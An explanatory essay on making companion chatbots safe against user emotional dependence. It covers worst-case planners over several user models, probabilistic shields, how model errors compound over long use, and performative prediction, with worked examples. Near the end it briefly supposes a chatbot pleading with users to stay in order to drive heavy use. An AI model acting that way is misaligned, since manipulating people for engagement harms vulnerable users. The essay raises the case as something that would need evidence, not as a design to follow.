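The robot's designers could treat fatigue as a known function of walking time. A chatbot has to estimate its user's stage from messages, which makes the calculation much harder. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, note that no algorithm can compute the exact best result for every partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) over an unlimited number of steps. Algorithms can do so over a fixed number of steps, but the known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A developer who wants an exact answer therefore has to limit the number of steps and keep the model small.

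The developer may also be unsure which user model is right. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) study the case where there are several candidate models, for example because experts disagree. They look for one policy that does well under all of them by maximising its worst result, because an average could hide a bad result under one model.

Choosing replies at random can help here. Suppose one reply helps only the first of two possible kinds of user, and another helps only the second. Always sending the same reply guarantees nothing, because the user may be of the other kind. Tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees a 50% chance of helping the user, whichever kind they are. Brice and colleagues prove that, with *n* candidate models, mixing at most *n* fixed policies is enough to get the best guarantee.

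### Choosing a reply by checking what could follow

Picano and Niyato keep the problem small by planning with five kinds of reply, which they call strategies, instead of with exact words. The user's relationship with the system can be in one of five stages:

- using the chatbot as a tool
- attributing thoughts and feelings to it
- adapting one's own behaviour to its apparent social role
- emotional attachment that extends into daily life
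- displacement of human relationships.

Only the last counts as harmful. Each strategy has a helpfulness score and a pressure, which makes a move to a higher or lower stage more likely.

| Strategy | Pressure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce companionship | +2 | 1.00 |
| Validate neutrally | +1 | 0.80 |
| Stay on the task | 0 | 0.60 |
| Challenge claims | −1 | 0.45 |
| Redirect to human relationships | −2 | 0.25 |

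The researchers assigned these scores, so "helpfulness" does not measure what users found helpful. They also assumed that the more a reply protects the user, the less it helps. That may be wrong for someone like Ruth, who might be glad to hear about the choir.

At each turn, the planner considers sequences of strategies for the next *k* turns. It assumes that the most protective strategy, redirecting the user to other people, will fill the rest of an eight-turn window. It then calculates the chance that the user stays out of the harmful stage for all eight turns. It does this under three candidate user models and keeps the lowest result:

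safety of a plan = minimum over candidate models θ of Pr_θ(no harmful stage within *L* turns).

Each candidate model has its own state estimate, because the same message can imply different current stages for the user under different models. A plan is admissible if its safety is at least 1 − δ. The chatbot carries out only the first step of an admissible plan, and the planner starts again after the user's next message.

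With five strategies, there are 25 two-step plans and 78,125 seven-step plans. To avoid checking them all, the planner builds plans one step at a time. After adding each step, it fills the remaining steps with the most protective strategy and calculates the safety of the result. If even this completed plan is too risky, the planner drops every plan that begins with the steps chosen so far. Rejecting one two-step opening removes 3,125 seven-step plans.

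Several first steps may survive the check. For each one, the planner adds up the weights of all the admissible plans that begin with it, where

weight of a plan = chance of staying safe × *e*^(total helpfulness).

It then selects the first step with the largest sum. For long plans, a neural network trained in advance estimates these sums. In tests, the choice based on these estimates matched the choice from the exact calculation in 91% to 100% of cases.

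### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose Owen can be in ordinary use, attached, or displaced, meaning that the chatbot has replaced his friends. The chatbot can send affirming or protective replies, and a developer is considering two candidate models with these invented probabilities per turn:

| Change | Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to attached | Affirming | 20% | 30% |
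| | Protective | 5% | 5% |
| Attached to displaced | Affirming | 10% | 15% |
| | Protective | 2% | 4% |
| Attached to ordinary | Affirming | 10% | 10% |
| | Protective | 30% | 20% |

The state estimate gives Owen a 90% chance of being in ordinary use and a 10% chance of being attached. The tolerance is 5% over three turns. The planner chooses two replies and assumes the third is protective.

Take the plan "affirming, then protective" under Model 2. After the affirming reply, the chances are

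ordinary: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.640

attached: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.345

displaced: 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015.

Applying the protective probabilities once gives 0.677 for ordinary use and 0.294 for attached. After the third reply, the chance that Owen has stayed safe throughout is 0.677 + 0.294 × 0.96 = 0.959, so the risk is 4.1%. The same steps give the other plans:

| First two replies | Risk, Model 1 | Risk, Model 2 | Admissible |
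|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming, affirming | 4.3% | 8.5% | No |
| Affirming, protective | 1.9% | 4.1% | Yes |
| Protective, affirming | 1.9% | 3.6% | Yes |
| Protective, protective | 0.7% | 1.4% | Yes |

Model 1 alone would allow two affirming replies in a row, but Model 2 rules them out. An affirming first reply is still admissible, because a safe plan begins with it.

The planner nevertheless chooses a protective first reply. When the helpfulness scores are 1.00 and 0.25 and Model 1 gives the chance of staying safe, the only admissible plan that starts with an affirming reply has a weight of 3.42. The two that start with a protective reply have weights of 3.43 and 1.64, which add up to 5.06.

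The next check supports this choice. If the chatbot had sent the affirming reply and Owen's next message contained no new information, the planner would check the next three turns from the updated estimate. Even three protective replies would carry a risk of 5.09% under Model 2, so no reply would be admissible. After a protective first reply, either kind of reply would pass the next check. An admissible reply therefore does not guarantee another one a turn later, because each check covers a turn that the previous check did not.

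### Results with simulated users

Picano and Niyato tested the planner on simulated users with low, medium or high susceptibility. For each setting, they ran 600 conversations of 30 turns and counted a conversation as harmed if the user ever reached the last stage. They compared the planner with seven simpler systems. These are the results for two-step plans and a 5% tolerance:

| System | How it chooses | Harm | Helpfulness |
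|---|---|---|---|
| Always helpful | Highest helpfulness score | 99.83% | 1.000 |
| Imitation of deployed chatbots | Reinforces or validates 70% of the time | 67.67% | 0.757 |
| Myopic shield | Most helpful admissible reply | 6.33% | 0.674 |
| Risk accumulation | Protects when a running risk score is high | 5.33% | 0.668 |
| Crisis detection | Protects when the top two stages are likely | 4.33% | 0.670 |
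| Filter with memory | Most helpful reply with low risk next turn | 3.33% | 0.675 |
| Message-only filter | Same, using only the latest message | 2.67% | 0.665 |
| Planner | Largest weight of admissible plans | 2.67% | 0.670 |

The planner had 16 harmed conversations and the filter with memory had 20, a difference that could easily be chance. The message-only filter did as little harm as the planner but was slightly less helpful. In this setting, looking ahead added almost nothing over a simple filter.

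When the researchers made protective replies less effective by halving the pressure of the most protective strategy, the planner's harm rate stayed at 2.67%, but that of the filter with memory rose to 17.83%, a difference far too large to be chance. The planner was only slightly less helpful than the filter, scoring 0.625 against 0.629. A stricter filter still had a harm rate of 7.17%, and its helpfulness fell to 0.615.

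The filter checks only the next turn, so it allows an affirming reply to a user who is two stages from harm, because the immediate risk is almost zero. The user then becomes attached, and weak protective replies can no longer reliably return them to a safer state. Strong protective replies still can, even when harm is close, so in that case the filter can safely intervene late. A developer deciding whether to build a planner should therefore first find out how well protective replies work, which nobody has measured for users over several months.

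The myopic shield uses the same admissibility check as the planner but chooses the most helpful reply that passes, like the affirming first reply in Owen's case. It had no admissible reply in 20.7% of turns, compared with 5.1% for the planner, which would be one or two turns in an average conversation of 30. When no reply is admissible, no plan under consideration meets the bound, so the guarantee does not apply.

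The myopic shield's harm rate of 6.33% is also above the 5% tolerance, which is consistent with the calculation because each check covers only eight turns of a 30-turn conversation. Each check also assumes that the chatbot will give protective replies after the planned steps, but it can choose other replies when it reaches those turns. Longer plans rely less on that assumption. With seven steps, the planner's harm rate fell to 0.17%, or one conversation in 600, and its helpfulness fell to 0.624. A system that always chose the safest plan caused no harm, but its helpfulness was about 0.25 because it redirected the user to other people almost every time.

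The simulated users changed according to the same kind of model that the planner used, so these results test the planning method, not whether that model fits real people. The calculation also covers only the choice of strategy, and a language model then writes the reply. If the language model is told to redirect Owen to his friends but mostly sympathises with him, the reply may have the effect of a different strategy.

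### When a protective reply backfires

The method of completing partial plans makes two assumptions about users. The first is that higher stages are never safer, meaning a user who starts a turn in a higher stage is at least as likely to end it beyond any given stage as one who starts in a lower stage. The second is that one strategy is the most protective in every stage and under every candidate model. If both hold, repeating that strategy is the safest way to finish any plan, so a partial plan that fails the check when completed this way has no safe completion.

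The first assumption could fail if people get help only once their trouble is obvious. Owen's friends may do nothing when he misses two Thursdays but turn up at his door when he has missed ten. He might then, for a while, be less likely to lose his friends than someone whose withdrawal nobody has noticed.

The second assumption is more doubtful. Redirecting a user to other people may work well for someone who has drifted away from friends. It could hurt Ruth, who has outlived most of hers, by reminding her that she has nobody to ring. A user who has just described being rejected by his family may take the same suggestion as another rejection. Challenging a claim could help someone with a passing suspicion but harden the view of someone who has defended it for a month. Some users may move to a less careful chatbot, and the first chatbot would have no record of what happened to them afterwards.

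Suppose Owen, once attached, takes protective replies as dismissals, so that they displace his friendships in 20% of turns instead of the 4% in Model 2. The plan with only protective replies would then have a risk of 6.2%, not the calculated 1.4%. Replacing the last protective reply with an affirming one would lower the risk to 5.7%, so ending with a protective reply would no longer be the safest choice.

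A developer can guard against this by adding a candidate model in which protective replies backfire for attached users. The worst-case calculation will then include that possibility, and its result for a complete plan will still be correct under every candidate. But no single strategy will be the most protective in every case, so a partial plan that fails the check may still have a safe completion, and the developer would have to search all the plans. That is feasible for the 78,125 plans that Picano and Niyato enumerated for comparison, but the number grows fivefold with each further step.

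The extra candidate model may also leave the planner with more turns in which no plan is admissible. If affirming replies are dangerous under one model and protective replies under another, every fixed plan may fail. Choosing among plans at random might meet the bound, as in the coin-toss example, but the planner considers only fixed plans. Asking Owen how he took the last suggestion might help more, because his answer could show which model fits him.

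### Shields

A developer may prefer to keep an existing chatbot and block its dangerous replies. A filter that blocks or replaces a system's unsafe actions is called a shield. The original kind blocks any action after which the system would no longer have a guaranteed way to avoid harm.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) builds such shields for systems with hidden states. The shield tracks every state the system might be in. Building it requires only a model of which changes are possible, not how likely they are, which helps when the probabilities are uncertain. However, the number of possible sets of states grows exponentially with the number of states. Five relationship stages have 31 non-empty sets, and the 243 combinations of fatigue, distress and other conditions in an earlier example have about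 10⁷³. By dividing a problem into parts, Carr and colleagues built shields for problems about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle, but that is still very far from 10⁷³ sets.

An absolute rule is also unsuitable for conversation, because almost any reply has a tiny chance of contributing to someone's dependence and the shield would have to block nearly everything. Probabilistic shields allow a small risk. The simplest ones examine each action separately and block it if it raises the risk too much. This puts no firm limit on the total risk, since three actions that each carry a 10% risk together carry a risk of about 27%.

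Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this problem has no perfect solution. A perfect shield would make every system safe and never interfere with one that was already safe. A shield can do both when the rule is absolute, but when the limit is a probability between 0 and 1, no shield can do both in some simple cases, even though the state is fully visible.

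Their example also applies to a chatbot. Suppose half of all conversations are with tired users and half with upset users, and a risky reply harms 10% of either group. The developer accepts harm in 5% of conversations overall.

| The chatbot sends risky replies to | Overall harm | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tired users only | 5% | Yes |
| Upset users only | 5% | Yes |
| Both | 10% | No |

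To make the last chatbot safe, the shield has to block risky replies to at least one group. Blocking them for tired users also interferes with the first chatbot, which was within the limit, and blocking them for upset users interferes with the second. In a conversation with a tired user, the first and last chatbots behave identically, and the shield has no information about how either would have treated an upset user.

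Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that give up part of the ideal. A pessimistic shield assumes that the chatbot takes the greatest possible risk in all other situations. It keeps total harm within the limit, but here it would block risky replies to both groups. In their experiments, it was as strict as an absolute shield. An optimistic shield assumes that the chatbot takes the least possible risk in all other situations. It would allow all three chatbots, including the one that causes 10% harm.

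A saturated shield lies between these two. It keeps harm within the limit but could not allow any more behaviour without exceeding it. It might permit risky replies to tired users and none to upset users, or the reverse. Neither choice is mathematically better, so the developer has to decide which group bears the risk. Heck and colleagues also show how to build a safe shield from logs by permitting a recorded choice only if the total risk stays within the limit. The order matters because choices permitted early can use up the allowance for later ones. New choices must also be permitted only after a conversation ends, since updates during a conversation can let unsafe behaviour through.

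Picano and Niyato's planner avoids this dilemma because it chooses the strategies itself and does not have to preserve another system's safe behaviour. Developers who use a shield can reduce the problem by testing the chatbot on simulated tired and upset users before release. This gives the shield information beyond the history of the current conversation, and the theorem applies only to shields that have nothing but that history. If the chatbot sends risky replies only to the tired users, the shield can allow those replies and block any risky reply to an upset user. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever the chatbot changed.

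## Errors in the user model and how they grow over time

The simulated users matched the planner's user model almost exactly, but real users will not. How much this matters depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and how many turns a guarantee covers.

### Where the planner's numbers come from

Picano and Niyato calibrated their user model on summary statistics from real conversations where they could find them.

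| Number | Role in the user model | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | How much likelier a move to the next stage is after a reinforcing reply than after a neutral one | Moore and colleagues |
| 1/8 | Chance per turn of returning to the previous stage after a neutral reply | Mehta and colleagues |
| 0.06 | Chance per turn of moving to the next stage after a neutral reply | No published source |
| Cue probabilities | How often each signal appears in each stage | 1,500 messages written by a language model |

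In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages after the user did. The planner instead needs the effect of the chatbot's reply on the user's next stage. The 7.4 must also be a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Romantic messages from the chatbot made up about 12% of all messages, so if they were independent, about 31% of three-message stretches would contain one, and 7.4 times 31% is more than 100%.

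The delusion study does estimate the chatbot's effect on the user, though for delusional statements and not for attachment. In its model, one delusional message from the chatbot multiplies the odds that the user's next message is delusional by about 1.7, and an unbroken run of them multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The choice of figure makes a large difference to a user with a 6% chance of escalating after a neutral reply:

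| Assumed effect of a reinforcing reply | Chance of moving up a stage |
|---|---|
| 7.4 times the probability | 44% |
| 7.4 times the odds | 32% |
| 2.5 times the odds | 14% |
| 1.7 times the odds | 10% |

If 7.4 is too high, the planner is more cautious about reinforcing replies than it needs to be.

The recovery rate may be wrong in the more dangerous direction. Picano and Niyato describe 1/8 as the reciprocal of a persistence of about eight turns in the delusion study, but the current version of that study gives half-lives of only 0.46 to 2.52 turns for the influence of a single message. The eight may come from the first version, from April 2026, in which Mehta and colleagues found that the chatbot's accumulated influence on the user at one message was significantly correlated with its level up to eight messages later. One message's influence fades quickly, but new delusional messages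 keep replenishing the total. The half-life of a single message's influence on the same pathway was already 0.80 turns in the first version, so the estimates barely changed. Picano and Niyato do not state which figure they used, so the source of the eight is an inference.

Eight messages is the point at which the correlation became too weak to distinguish from zero, not an average duration, and it depends on the amount of data. If a correlation shrinks by 30% with each message, a study able to detect correlations above 0.05 would report that it lasts eight messages, and one able to detect correlations above 0.01 would report twelve.

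Neither figure measures how long a person stays attached to a chatbot. At a recovery rate of 1/8 per turn, 93% of attached users would drop back at least one stage within 20 neutral turns, if they did not escalate first. Someone who exchanged 20 neutral turns in an evening would usually end the evening less attached, which is hard to reconcile with how slowly emotional dependence changes.

The 6% escalation rate has no source to check, and the results are very sensitive to it. A user who treats the chatbot as a tool is four stages away from harm. The chance of four upward moves in a row is the fourth power of the escalation rate, so doubling the rate makes that sequence 16 times as likely.

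The accuracy of the cue probabilities depends on how well a language model imitates people. Picano and Niyato had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write 100 messages for each of three user profiles in each of five stages, telling it to hint at the relationship without describing it. Three other small models then labeled the messages for four cues, such as treating the chatbot as a social counterpart. Suppose a cue appears in 60% of the machine-written messages for the harmful stage and 10% of the others, but among real users the rates are 30% and 20%. If the planner puts the probability that a user is in the harmful stage at 10%, seeing the cue should raise it to 14%, but the planner would raise it to 40%.

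Picano and Niyato also tested the cue extraction on 177 real messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They used labels from large language models as the correct answers and left out cases where the label was uncertain. The test could measure whether the extractors found the cues, but not how often people in each stage produce them, because the writers' stages were unknown. Even with simulated users, the stage to which the planner gave the highest probability was wrong in 44% of turns.

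### How a small error per turn adds up

The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the user model's probabilities for the next turn are within *e* of the true ones by this measure, for every stage and every reply, then the calculated probability of harm within *L* turns is off by at most *L* × *e*.

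To see why, imagine a real user and a modelled user who start in the same stage and receive the same replies. It is possible to pair their random moves so that they separate in any given turn with probability at most *e*. They then stay together for all *L* turns with probability at least (1 − *e*)^*L*, and their outcomes can differ only if they have separated. So

|true probability − calculated probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − *e*)^*L* ≤ *L* × *e*.

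The table uses *e* = 0.01, or one percentage point per turn. The last column shows how much the model underestimates the chance that a resilient user has become vulnerable at least once, when the modeled chance is 2% per turn and the true chance is 3%.

| Turns | *L* × *e* | 1 − (1 − *e*)^*L* | Gap for 2% against 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

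By 100 turns, the simple bound is uninformative because no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. The tighter bound is little better, but no general bound could improve on it, because the error is exactly 1 − 0.99^*L* when a model assigns harm zero probability and the true risk is 1% per turn. The last column shows that real errors can be much smaller. The gap in that column eventually shrinks because nearly everyone has become vulnerable at some point under both sets of numbers.

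Recovery also limits some errors. With a 5% chance of recovery, the same mistake shifts the share of vulnerable users by no more than about nine percentage points, however long use continues. Recovery helps less with a guarantee that a user never comes to harm, because someone who recovers has still been harmed.

A mistake in the first estimate of the user's state also adds to the total error, but only once. If the chatbot chooses its replies based on what the user writes, mistakes in the cue probabilities add error every turn, because they can lead to different replies.

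Guarantees can fail this way even over a few turns. The calculated risk of Owen's plan, one affirming reply followed by two protective ones, was 4.1% over three turns. With *e* = 0.01, the true risk could be as high as 7.1%, above the tolerance of 5%. A developer can allow for this by subtracting the possible error from the tolerance. Over 30 turns, however, an error of one percentage point per turn adds up to more than the 5% tolerance, so even a calculated risk of zero would not be low enough.

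A 30-turn guarantee at 5% requires *e* to be below about 0.17 percentage points. Estimating a 6% probability to that precision, with 95% confidence, takes about 78,000 independent observed turns for each stage and kind of reply, all from users whose stage is known. Estimating it to within one percentage point takes only about 2,200.

### A short window and a long period of use

The planner's safety check covers eight turns. If each of 100 successive windows independently carried a 5% risk, the chance of no harm in any of them would be

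0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

Someone who exchanges eight turns a day would complete 100 windows in a little over three months. The largest log that Moore and colleagues analysed contains 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 104 exchanges a day. At that pace, 100 windows take about eight days.

The users most at risk may also get through windows fastest. In the same logs, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative point in a conversation. This is only a correlation, but if attached users talk more, a bound measured in turns protects them for fewer days.

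The windows may not be independent. If 5% of users were harmed in the first window and nobody was harmed later, every window would meet its bound and the total risk would stay at 5%. The total could also grow if different users were harmed in later windows, so the bound for one window can't be used as a bound for the whole period.

The simulations show the same problem on a smaller scale, because each 30-turn conversation spanned nearly four windows. The table compares the two-step planner with the myopic shield, which picks the most helpful reply that passes the check. The last column shows what would happen if the windows were independent and each used its full tolerance.

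| Tolerance per window | Harm in 30 turns, planner | Harm in 30 turns, myopic shield | Independent windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.17% | 2.17% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 2.67% | 6.33% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 7.67% | 16.67% | 32.6% |
| 20% | 16.50% | 31.67% | 56.7% |

At every setting, the shield's harm rate over a conversation exceeded the tolerance for one window. The planner's rate stayed below that tolerance, but the eight-turn check did not guarantee this, and a longer conversation would have given harm more time to occur.

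A developer could divide a long-term risk tolerance among the windows. Allowing each of 100 windows a risk of 0.05% keeps the total at most 5%, whether or not the windows are independent. But the model's error must then also stay within 0.05% per window, or about 0.006 percentage points per turn. By the calculation above, estimating the model that precisely requires about 55 million observed turns for each stage and kind of reply.

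### How wide a set of candidate models should be

Requiring the bound to hold under several user models protects against the errors that those models cover. Picano and Niyato use three models for each profile, a main one and two alternatives whose parameters are up to 25% higher or lower. If those changes are random and independent, there is a one-in-four chance that neither alternative has a higher escalation rate than the main model.

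A range of 25% either side of the average is also narrow compared with the differences between people. In the April version of the delusion study, the strength of the chatbot's influence on the user averaged 1.27, with a standard deviation of 0.63 between people. If this strength follows a bell curve, the range includes only about 39% of people, though the standard deviation is a rough estimate.

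Widening the set has a cost, because the chatbot may send only replies that are safe under every candidate. Return to Owen's three-turn example and its Model 1, and add a second candidate in which all escalation probabilities are higher by the same factor. These are the risks under the second candidate:

| Escalation in the second model | One affirming reply, then two protective | Three protective replies | First replies allowed at 5% |
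|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Model 1 | 1.9% | 0.7% | Either |
| 25% higher | 2.6% | 0.9% | Either |
| Twice as high | 5.1% | 1.8% | Protective only |
| Four times as high | 14.3% | 5.1% | None |

Errors larger than a factor of four are quite possible. If attachment lasts about 20 days in someone who exchanges ten turns a day, the recovery rate is around 1/200 per turn, which is 25 times lower than 1/8. The set protects such a user only if it is wide enough to include them, and a set that wide may rule out most useful replies.

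Adding safer candidates does not change the worst case, so a developer should widen the set towards faster escalation and slower recovery. The range for each number should be wider when the evidence for it is weaker, so the 6% rate needs a wider range than a rate measured in thousands of users. Narrowing the range requires data on how people actually change.

### Data on longer spans

Picano and Niyato conclude that their user model still needs validation on longitudinal data, meaning repeated observations of the same people. Simulated users can easily supply a year of conversation, but convincing messages don't show that the users change at a realistic rate. A simulator that escalates in 6% of turns and one that escalates in 20% can write equally believable messages, so a judge who reads single messages cannot tell which rate is right. The messages themselves can also be unreliable. Bentley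 and colleagues found that their simulated users often failed to disclose distress as openly or as guardedly as instructed.

A better test compares the simulator's forecasts with what happens to real people. If it predicts that 5% of users will become dependent within three months, about 10 out of 200 should. If 20 did, the forecast would be hard to defend, because a true rate of 5% would produce 20 or more cases less than 1% of the time.

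Controlled trials can provide such comparisons over shorter periods. The longest trial that Mitchell and colleagues describe, by Skjuve and colleagues, lasted 12 weeks. They warn that participants drop out, that people may behave differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations, and that volunteers may not be typical.

Donated logs cover longer periods. Of the 19 that Moore and colleagues analysed, 11 have usable dates and span between 346 and 1,006 days. The logs often omit part of a person's history, and they contain no formal diagnoses or health outcomes. They come from people who had reported harm, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of ordinary users escalate.

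The logs can still show whether a model assumes the wrong pattern of change over time. Fourteen of them contain more than one conversation, and in 12 of those the longest conversation came in the first half of the person's history, including five where it came within the first 15%. A model in which conversations grow longer as a person becomes more involved would fit these logs badly, though length is only a rough sign of involvement.

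Diary studies can record what logs leave out, such as a call from Owen's lawyer or a day when he did not use the chatbot, but they are usually too small to measure rare changes. Eight of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed kept diaries for four weeks. Daily entries from all eight would cover 224 days. If people had a 2% chance of becoming vulnerable each day, those days would include only four or five such changes.

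In their August 2026 proposal, Mitchell and colleagues call for datasets that pair long-term conversations with measures of how the users are doing. Psychologists already have validated questionnaires for loneliness and well-being, and newer ones cover compulsive use of chatbots and emotional attachment to them. Such data would link what people write to their condition, which the 1,500 machine-written messages cannot do. Mitchell and colleagues also call for measures of how interactions change people's behaviour, and for training methods that use these measures to reduce long-term harm.

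Estimating questionnaire scores from the text alone would take fewer resources. Mitchell and colleagues caution that without proper validation, such estimates are only weak approximations, specific to the setting in which they were made.

Weekly questionnaires cannot provide probabilities for each turn, but a guarantee covering a year may not need them. A model that advances one week at a time covers a year in 52 steps, while one that advances turn by turn needs 2,920 at eight turns a day. If each step has an error of 0.1 percentage points, the total error is at most about 5 points for the weekly model and about 95 for the turn-by-turn model. If each week counts as independent, measuring a weekly probability of 6% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 217,000 person-weeks for each stage and kind of chatbot, or about 4,200 people answering every week for a year. That is far more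 than in any of the trials described here, but a tiny fraction of the 700 million people who use the leading systems each week.

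## How deployment changes the people a guarantee was checked against

Even if a developer measured every probability in the user model correctly, the chatbot would still change how many users are in each state, as it did in the two-state example. Other software that makes predictions about people has the same problem, and machine-learning researchers have developed a theory of it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

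If a navigation system predicts that a side road is the fastest way home from a concert, thousands of drivers may take it and jam it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain performative prediction, in which releasing a model changes the data it has to predict. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea to machine learning in 2020. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data once a model with settings θ is in use. For a chatbot, θ would describe how it replies, and D(θ) would give the share of users in each state.

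In this original form the population has no memory, and it responds to each model as if no other had come before. That suits drivers choosing a route better than people who have talked to a chatbot for six months. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add memory with the update rule

*d*′ = Tr(*d*; θ).

Here *d* is the current distribution, *d*′ is the next one, and Tr is the transition map, which depends on both the current population and the system in use. The two-state example from the start is a simple case, in which affirming replies change the vulnerable share from *v* to 0.93*v* + 0.02.

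### When the population settles

A population is at equilibrium under a given system if using the system leaves the population's distribution unchanged, so that Tr(*d*; θ) = *d*. In the two-state example, this happens when 28.6% of users are vulnerable.

Whether a population reaches an equilibrium depends on how strongly it responds. Brown and colleagues describe this with a number ε that satisfies

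distance between next populations ≤ ε × (distance between present populations + distance between systems).

If ε is below 1 and the developer keeps the same system deployed, any two starting populations grow more alike with every step and converge to the same equilibrium. In the two-state example, a difference of 10 percentage points in the vulnerable share shrinks to 9.3 after one session and to 4.8 after ten.

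Developers usually retrain their systems on recent data, so the system changes along with the population. Retraining after every step is sure to settle down if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

where β limits how quickly the slope of the training error can change, and γ is the error's minimum curvature. System and population then approach a stable pair: the system fits the population best, and the population is at equilibrium under the system. Since β is never smaller than γ, ε must be below one half.

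Retraining can fail to settle when ε is larger. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, each new model predicts the latest outcome, and the next outcome is 1 + ε × (latest outcome + prediction). Each retraining multiplies the gap between successive models by 2ε, so the gap shrinks by a fifth each time if ε is 0.4 and grows by a fifth if ε is 0.6.

The condition is hard to meet when people change slowly. The two-state population keeps 93% of any difference from one session to the next, so ε is at least 0.93 and the left side of the condition is at least 1.86. The retraining theorem therefore gives no guarantee here, partly because it uses one ε for two kinds of sensitivity. If *a* measures how much of a difference between populations survives a step, and *b* measures how much a change in the system moves the population, the same reasoning requires only *a* + *b*β/γ < 1. With *a* = 0.93,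 the retraining term *b*β/γ must be below 0.07, and slower recovery would require each retraining to have an even smaller effect.

Sometimes no single version of a system is stable. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give an example where the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining switches the prediction between 0 and 1 forever. A chatbot could behave similarly if its developer turned on protective replies when estimated risk was high and turned them off once the replies had lowered that risk. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing at random among the successive versions from a suitable learning method is always stable, however people respond. But stable only means that no other single version would have fitted the resulting data better, so a stable chatbot could still harm a large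 share of its users.

### What a check at the equilibrium requires

If *H*(θ, *d*) is the average harm that system θ causes in population *d*, passing a test before release shows that *H*(θ, *d*₀) is below the limit, where *d*₀ is the initial population. A guarantee for long-term use also requires *H*(θ, *d*_θ) to be below the limit, where *d*_θ is the equilibrium population under that system. The two-state chatbot meets the first condition, with average harm of 0.2%, but fails the second, with 1.5%.

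The developer can run the second test without comparing all possible chatbots. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability can be checked using only the distribution that a model itself produces, whereas proving a model optimal requires knowing what every other model would produce. A limit on harm can also be checked using only the model's own distribution. But that distribution appears only after people have used the system, so before release the developer has to calculate it from estimated transition probabilities.

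The calculation magnifies errors. If the estimate of the vulnerable share after one session is always one percentage point too low, the estimated equilibrium is too low by 0.01 / 0.07, or about 14 percentage points. Brown and colleagues also warn that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They advise reading their results as conditional statements.

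A developer could take a direct measurement from a pilot group by keeping the system unchanged until the group's share of vulnerable users settled. Starting from 2%, that share takes 46 sessions to come within one percentage point of its equilibrium, which is under seven weeks for someone who uses the chatbot daily but most of a year for someone who uses it weekly. The chatbot would also make some participants vulnerable during the pilot.

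Checking only the equilibrium can miss harm that occurs before the system reaches it. Suppose a companion app launches mainly among lonely people, 60% of whom are already vulnerable. Harm occurs in about 3% of sessions at first and falls towards 1.5%, so the developer has to check the start as well.

If the developer releases a new version every month, the population may never settle. Setting limits that every version must meet is then more useful. Suppose that in each session, under every version, at most 2% of resilient users become vulnerable and at least 5% of vulnerable users recover. If the vulnerable share starts below 28.6%, it can never rise above that level, whatever the order of releases. The developer could check harm once, at a vulnerable share of 28.6%, and the result would cover all versions that meet the two conditions.

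### Counting users and counting sessions

So far everyone has used the chatbot equally often. Suppose instead that each step of the example is a week, that resilient users hold one session a week, and that vulnerable users hold three. The vulnerable share of sessions is then

3*v* / (3*v* + 1 − *v*).

| | Vulnerable share of users | Vulnerable share of sessions | Harm per session | Sessions per user per week |
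|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 2.0% | 5.8% | 0.38% | 1.04 |
| At equilibrium | 28.6% | 54.5% | 2.77% | 1.57 |

In the test at release, harm per session is still within the 0.5% limit, even with the extra sessions counted. At equilibrium, more than half of all sessions are with vulnerable users, and harm per session is more than five times the limit. Sessions per user have risen by 51%, which a company tracking only engagement could mistake for success.

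The table's result depends on the assumption that people recover with time, perhaps because friends visit or a divorce is settled, and that extra sessions do not speed up recovery. If vulnerable users instead had a 5% chance of recovering after every session, their three weekly sessions would give them three chances a week. About 11.8% of users would then be vulnerable at equilibrium, and they would account for 28.6% of sessions. Anyone building a user model therefore has to state whether each rate applies per session or per week.

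The share of vulnerable users in a test sample also depends on whether the developer samples accounts or conversations. At the equilibrium in the table, vulnerable users would account for 28.6% of randomly sampled accounts and 54.5% of randomly sampled conversations. Among published figures, OpenAI's estimates count weekly users, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations.

### People change, use more, or leave

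Vulnerable users can account for a larger share of a chatbot's sessions over time because more users become vulnerable, because already vulnerable users use it more, or because the people who join differ from those who leave. In a hypothetical example of each, their share rises from 2% at release to 28.6% later.

| Cause | What happens | Vulnerable share of users | Vulnerable share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
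| People change | Each week, 2% of resilient users become vulnerable and 5% of vulnerable users recover | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Affected people use it more | Vulnerable users come to hold 19.6 sessions for each one that other users hold | 2.0% | 28.6% |
| Different people stay | Resilient users leave after 5 weeks on average, vulnerable users after 98 | 28.6% | 28.6% |

Harm per session rises to 1.5% in every case, so a guarantee about sessions fails whatever the cause. But people become vulnerable only in the first case. The chatbot may have caused the heavy use in the second case, for instance by pleading with people to stay, but that needs separate evidence.

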